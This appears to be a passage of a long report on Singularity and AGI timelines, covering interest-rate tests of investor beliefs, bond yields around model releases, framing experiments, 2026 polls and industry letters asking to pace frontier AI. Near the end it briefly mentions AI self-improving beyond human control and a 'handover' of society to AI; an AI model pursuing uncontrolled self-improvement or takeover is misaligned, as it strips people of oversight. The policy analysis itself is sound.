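Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, because AI agents still lacked basic abilities such as learning continually from experience. He also expected AGI to blend into rich countries' usual economic growth of about 2% a year. He is one of the few forecasters to address how sudden the change would be as well as when it would come. However, he made these forecasts over a year ago, at about the time that the acceleration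 METR reports began.

Yann LeCun told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks that AI has to learn how the physical world behaves, and he has a commercial interest in being right because he founded a company to build such systems. Faster progress in programming doesn't refute him, because he never claimed that language models would be bad at it. Even if he is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen in the next few years if language models could do the research that finds the better method. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think they could, but Kirgis and colleagues' study gives some reason for doubt, because the agents in it dropped their ambitious ideas after small tests.

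### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test of expectations about AI that uses real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, instead of stated opinions. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. If many people expected either outcome, fewer would be willing to lend, and borrowers would have to pay them more. Real interest rates would therefore rise whether investors expected AI to bring abundance or to cause human extinction.

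The simplest version of the argument is a standard formula from economics:

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The Greek letter ρ (rho) measures how much people discount the future, which includes the chance that they will not live to see it. The letter σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to consume much more in some years than in others. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. With ρ at 1%, the formula gives these real interest rates:

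| σ | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 61% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% |

They count growth of 30% a year as transformative. Whichever σ is right, the real interest rate it implies would be far above anything in their data, in which real rates never exceeded 5%. They also found that, as the formula predicts, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. But this test covers only a few decades and ordinary growth rates, so applying the formula to 30% growth is a very long extrapolation.

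The test cannot distinguish a gradual takeoff from a sudden one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note in the online post where they first set it out that only the level of consumption by the time the bond is due matters.

The real interest rate on thirty-year American government bonds rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on 31 March 2026, when Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He attributed much of the increase since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation, and thought AI companies' heavy borrowing for data centres probably added to it. He concluded that investors do not confidently expect growth of 10% or 30% a year any time soon, although they might expect something like the boom of the late 1990s.

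The word "confidently" matters because a small chance of explosive growth would barely raise interest rates. Suppose that σ is 1 and that growth will either stay at 2% for thirty years or jump to 30% after the first twenty. If investors were certain of the jump, the thirty-year rate would be about 12.3%, compared with 3% if they were certain it wouldn't happen. If they gave the jump a 50% chance, the rate would be 5.1%, and at a 10% chance it would be only 3.3%. Investors value bonds mainly for the futures in which they will need the money, so a small chance of becoming extremely rich hardly changes what a bond is worth to them. A 10% chance of extinction within the thirty years would also raise the rate by about a third of a percentage point, for much the same reason.

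On these assumptions, the whole rise from 1.6% to 2.75% could have come from investors raising the chance they give explosive growth from zero to about 31%. That is very probably not the cause, since inflation and borrowing explain the rise well enough. But a low interest rate is poor evidence that investors dismiss explosive growth. Shorter-term bonds are a better test of whether they expect the shortest timelines. In this example, a 50% chance that growth would jump after five years would raise the ten-year rate from 3% to 7.7%.

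### Objections to reading beliefs from interest rates

Some economists doubt that interest rates would rise at all. Uncertainty lowers rates because people who fear a bad outcome save more. In Chow and colleagues' formula for uncertain growth, the rate falls by the variance of growth divided by 2σ². With σ at 1, a rise of three percentage points in expected growth would leave the rate unchanged if the standard deviation of growth also rose from zero to about 25 points.

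Inequality could have a similar effect. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which AI does most human work and people differ in what they own. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero, and the extra return shareholders earn for taking risk rises from 6% to over 20%. Workers who fear losing their wages have good reason to save, even while the economy booms. In reply to a simpler version of this objection, Chow and colleagues had argued that the wealthy have the most influence on prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. Their first argument is persuasive only if the people who get rich from AI also set the price of safe bonds.

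Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth, for example whether it brings more of the same goods or new ones. People have little reason to save for a fifth television, but they might save a lot if they expect a treatment that adds thirty years of healthy life. Chow and colleagues accept that such saving might keep rates flat despite explosive growth, but the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

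Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues argued that readers can either believe the market and expect transformative AI to take decades, or bet against it by borrowing cheaply or wagering that real rates will rise. They thought there could easily be a trillion dollars to gain in American government bonds alone. For someone who expects extinction, the bet pays only if other investors come to agree before it happens, since nobody can collect afterwards. This weakens the usual reason to trust prices, which is that better-informed people will trade until the price is right.

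Stock prices are no easier to interpret. Faster growth raises company profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates change when AI news arrives, rather than their level. Its latest version, from July 2026, covers US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took each release as a sign of explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields (the interest that the bonds pay at their current price) should have risen. Instead, they fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

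Chance is a plausible alternative explanation, because much else moved bond prices in those years. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with thousands of sets of random dates. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. A second method put the figure at 8%. For a window of 30 days, the figures were 13% and 15%, too high to rule out chance. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

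The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, as one would expect if investors were reacting to the pace of AI progress rather than to other events at the same time.

Investors' reasoning is much less clear. In the simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points a year. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls in yields this way in 2025. It would be odd for good news about AI to make people expect less growth, and the newer version gives more room to other explanations. AI might shift wealth away from the households that buy safe bonds, increase the savings of the rich, or make government bonds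 safer by improving the government's finances. Each could lower yields even if investors expected faster growth.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell after the release of closed models, which only their owners control, but rose after the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This would make sense if investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely, so that more people could expect to be richer.

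The combined effects also do not match the path of interest rates. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, long-term rates would have dropped by about three points by the end of 2025. But the thirty-year real rate was more than a point higher in March 2026 than at the end of 2022. Either other factors raised it by around four points, or most of the falls did not last much beyond the six weeks in which Andrews and Farboodi observed them.

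## How the framing affects public expectations and policy

Bond yields reflect what investors expect, but expectations about AI can also change what happens. A government that expects a Singularity in one year will act differently from one that expects it in thirty, and so will a company deciding how many chips to buy. Commentators make strong claims about what happens when people are told that a Singularity is near. Researchers have tested only a few of these claims, mostly by asking people questions after they read a short text.

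### How an awaited Singularity could change behaviour

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that makes itself true. For example, when depositors wrongly fear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Sociologists of expectations, including Harro van Lente and Mads Borup, later studied how promises affect technological development. A promise attracts money and researchers, and engineers then feel obliged to fulfill it. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers wrote the trend into a shared road map, and each company worked to keep up because it expected its rivals to.

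In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in a memo that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* reported the memo along with Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, Alexandr Wang's previous company, and signing bonuses said to reach $100 million. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the belief caused the spending, because Meta was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Despite the investment, Meta's models still trailed its rivals' in November 2026.

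Predictions of rapid AI progress can also be self-defeating, because officials who believe AI is advancing dangerously fast may slow it down. According to Fortune (2026), export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities.

Another argument is that waiting for one great moment makes people overlook change that comes in steps. *WHO and artificial intelligence* separates "strong" stories about AI, such as the Singularity and superintelligence, from "weak" ones about specific applications, and reports that academic and public debate mostly repeats the strong ones. An expert interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories about AGI are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make AGI the greatest risk.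 The Week reports that Marcus doubts there will be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the Singularity. If Bostrom is right that people could cross the threshold without noticing, a government that waits for an obvious sign will wait too long. "AI as Normal Technology" avoids this problem by describing AI's spread as a process without a threshold.

A deadline can also help people prepare. Programmers repaired a great deal of old software in the late 1990s because they knew when the year 2000 would arrive. Nobody has a comparable date for the Singularity, so it is less useful for organizing preparation, but the example shows that expecting a single moment does not always lead to neglect.

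Repeated announcements of the Singularity might make people ignore later warnings about AI, as false alarms do. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. Musk has announced the Singularity several times, but no one seems to have measured whether such announcements have this effect.

The remaining worry is that people who think superintelligence is inevitable will stop asking whether they want it. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* argued in 2023 that the public was already debating only how to control a superhuman machine, not whether to build one. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* similarly describes AI companies designing a post-AGI social contract before the public has decided that it wants one. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his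 job, expressed this resignation to a reporter: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is only one person, though, and no experiment appears to have isolated the effect of calling AI inevitable.

### What experiments have found

Critics often claim that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Between February and June 2024, participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. In the first experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second,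 they instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third used all three ratings.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was as follows:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
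|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, the change would be negative. Only one change is negative, its p-value is just above the usual 5% threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Reading about catastrophe therefore does not seem to make people worry less about present harms, at least in the short run.

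But five headlines in one sitting cannot show the effects of years of coverage. The distraction argument is also largely about politicians' time and research budgets, which are limited in a way that worry is not. A parliament could spend its few hours on AI discussing extinction while its voters still worried about both kinds of risk, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test for that.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing the pre-Singularity framing, because they varied the date. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, telling some that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060, while a control group received no date. The abstract of their paper, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal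 basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not change which policies they supported.

In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast raised people's worry about losing jobs by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible. That is plausible, but a significant result for one date and insignificant results for the others do not prove that the dates had different effects. People who were not worried by the 2026 forecast have also been right so far, since mass unemployment has not arrived.

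Zhang also found in three earlier experiments that making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (summarized in *No Rage Against Machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

Political statements had more effect than Menon and Zhang found for dates. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave some of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. Among those given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These statements promised particular policies. Menon and Zhang may have found so little effect because a date doesn't indicate what anyone could do.

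In the control group, 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject, and the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that share by about three points. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign one. The balanced statement made readers want more intervention but less willing to sign, even though it told them the future was uncertain. This suggests that a sense of inevitability was not what kept people from acting, but the evidence is indirect because the statement differed from the others in several ways. The survey also dates from late 2024.

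Campaigners have also tested messages about AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They attribute its poor showing to people's reluctance to think about death, their tendency to underestimate exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. These explanations draw on established psychology, but the message test doesn't show why existential risk did badly.

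*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026. The most successful message with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophe. People may find a warning about the future easier to accept when they can see the steps leading up to it. However, focus groups are small, and a good reaction during a session is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind.

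No one seems to have tested whether people who hear that a Singularity is near save less, change careers or put off having children. The falls in bond yields after model releases could reflect a change in saving, but they do not show what any household decided. The most direct test of the framing would be an experiment that gives two groups the same facts about AI and tells only one of them that this is the Singularity. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap, but no one seems to have run it.

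### What the polls of 2026 add

In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so talk of inevitability has not stopped most people from wanting a say in it.

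Public concern about advanced AI predates the declarations of 2025 and 2026. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) surveyed Americans between 2021 and 2023 and found widespread support for slowing down advanced AI. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which summarizes the same project, adds that people expected AGI within five years. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), many respondents put human-level AI more than 20 years away. The questions differed, so the gap may not be a real difference between the countries. To find out whether the declarations added to the concern, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after.

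Most Americans want AI to slow down but not stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Those wishes conflict if the United States slows down alone, but an agreement with China could satisfy both.

The answers offered to respondents matter as much in public polls as in expert surveys. In a 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between approaches to advanced AI. A majority preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or no rules at all. Someone could consistently give both answers, since advanced AI need not be superintelligent.

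People can be concerned about an issue without treating it as a priority. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. By autumn 2026, however, AI had become an issue in several major American election races, partly through disputes over data centres, which are visible to the public.

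### The charges of hype and religion

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in a 2023 essay for *Scientific American* that people should attend to AI's real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that promises of paradise and fears of doom both help sell AI, since both describe it as enormously powerful. Riemer and Peter make a related point about the Hugging Face break-in. They argue that because chatbots talk like us, we imagine a mind behind the words, and a security failure starts to "sound like an awakening".

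*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* claims that rich countries' focus on existential risk draws more capital into the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. It does not measure this effect, which would be hard to separate from ordinary commercial demand for AI.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared predictions by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In both, a troubled world soon gives way to a perfect one, where people live on in new and better bodies. In the modern predictions, computers that hold human minds take the place of the resurrection. Geraci also argued that such popular books helped win prestige and money for robotics and AI research, so in his account the predictions may be partly self-fulfilling.

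A prediction of the Singularity can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Fear of nuclear war resembles the end of the world in scripture even more closely, and nuclear weapons exist. But the resemblance is a reason to give less weight to how many people believe the prediction and how fervently, because people may be drawn to stories of imminent transformation whether or not one is coming. METR's and Epoch's measurements do not depend on anyone's fervour, so critics have to answer them on other grounds.

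*Big bang, low bar* responds to critics who told the *Washington Post* that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". It argues, as its title suggests, that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. This is a fair reason to study the risk, but it cannot show that a Singularity is near. Anyone can invent a disaster bad enough to deserve attention by this standard, so there must still be evidence that its probability is more than negligible.

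### Slowing down, racing and preparing

On 28 July 2026, three days after Altman's podcast remark came out, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and their number later reached 1,224. They said that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control, a cautious version of Good's intelligence explosion. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

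The open letter's signatories called for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination. A person could support building the tools for that coordination while thinking that nobody should use them yet. Some coverage nevertheless turned the letter into a request to slow down at once, including the CNN report in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

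Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies wanted help because each might prefer that all of them slow down, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development in June, modeled loosely on nuclear arms control. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled fits both his suspicion and the company's claim that it cannot safely slow down alone.

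In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination within the industry and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can be useful even without runaway progress, so the first step is the easiest to defend to a sceptic.

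President Trump refused to slow AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The idea of an intelligence explosion can strengthen this argument, because a small lead could become decisive if a runaway is coming. On the exponential curve from the theoretical discussion, a rival following the same path six months behind the leader always has about 61% of the leader's level. On the runaway curve with p at 1.5, that rival has a quarter of the leader's level after a year and a half, and about a thirty-sixth after 1.9 years.

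But if progress follows that curve, people will have very little time to correct a mistake, and a lead is worth little to a country that cannot control what it has built. The case for racing depends on both runaway progress and confidence that the winner will stay in charge. Trump did not reject all precautions. In September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

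When Wang announced on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving, he warned that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also criticized colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. The next day he said that "this path is not inevitable" and that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

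Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian wanted companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiated a deal with China. According to Common Dreams, Representative Yassamin Ansari and Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Wang's post by demanding a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders was repeating an earlier demand. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency.

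Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the premise that superintelligence is coming. He has commercial reasons both to encourage the idea and to dismiss it, since excitement about superintelligence helps sell Nvidia's chips while fear of it could lead governments to restrict them. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, also thinks that no superintelligence is coming, but she considers the people who control today's AI, whom she calls "technofascists", a serious danger. Someone can therefore reject the Singularity and still want to restrain AI companies.
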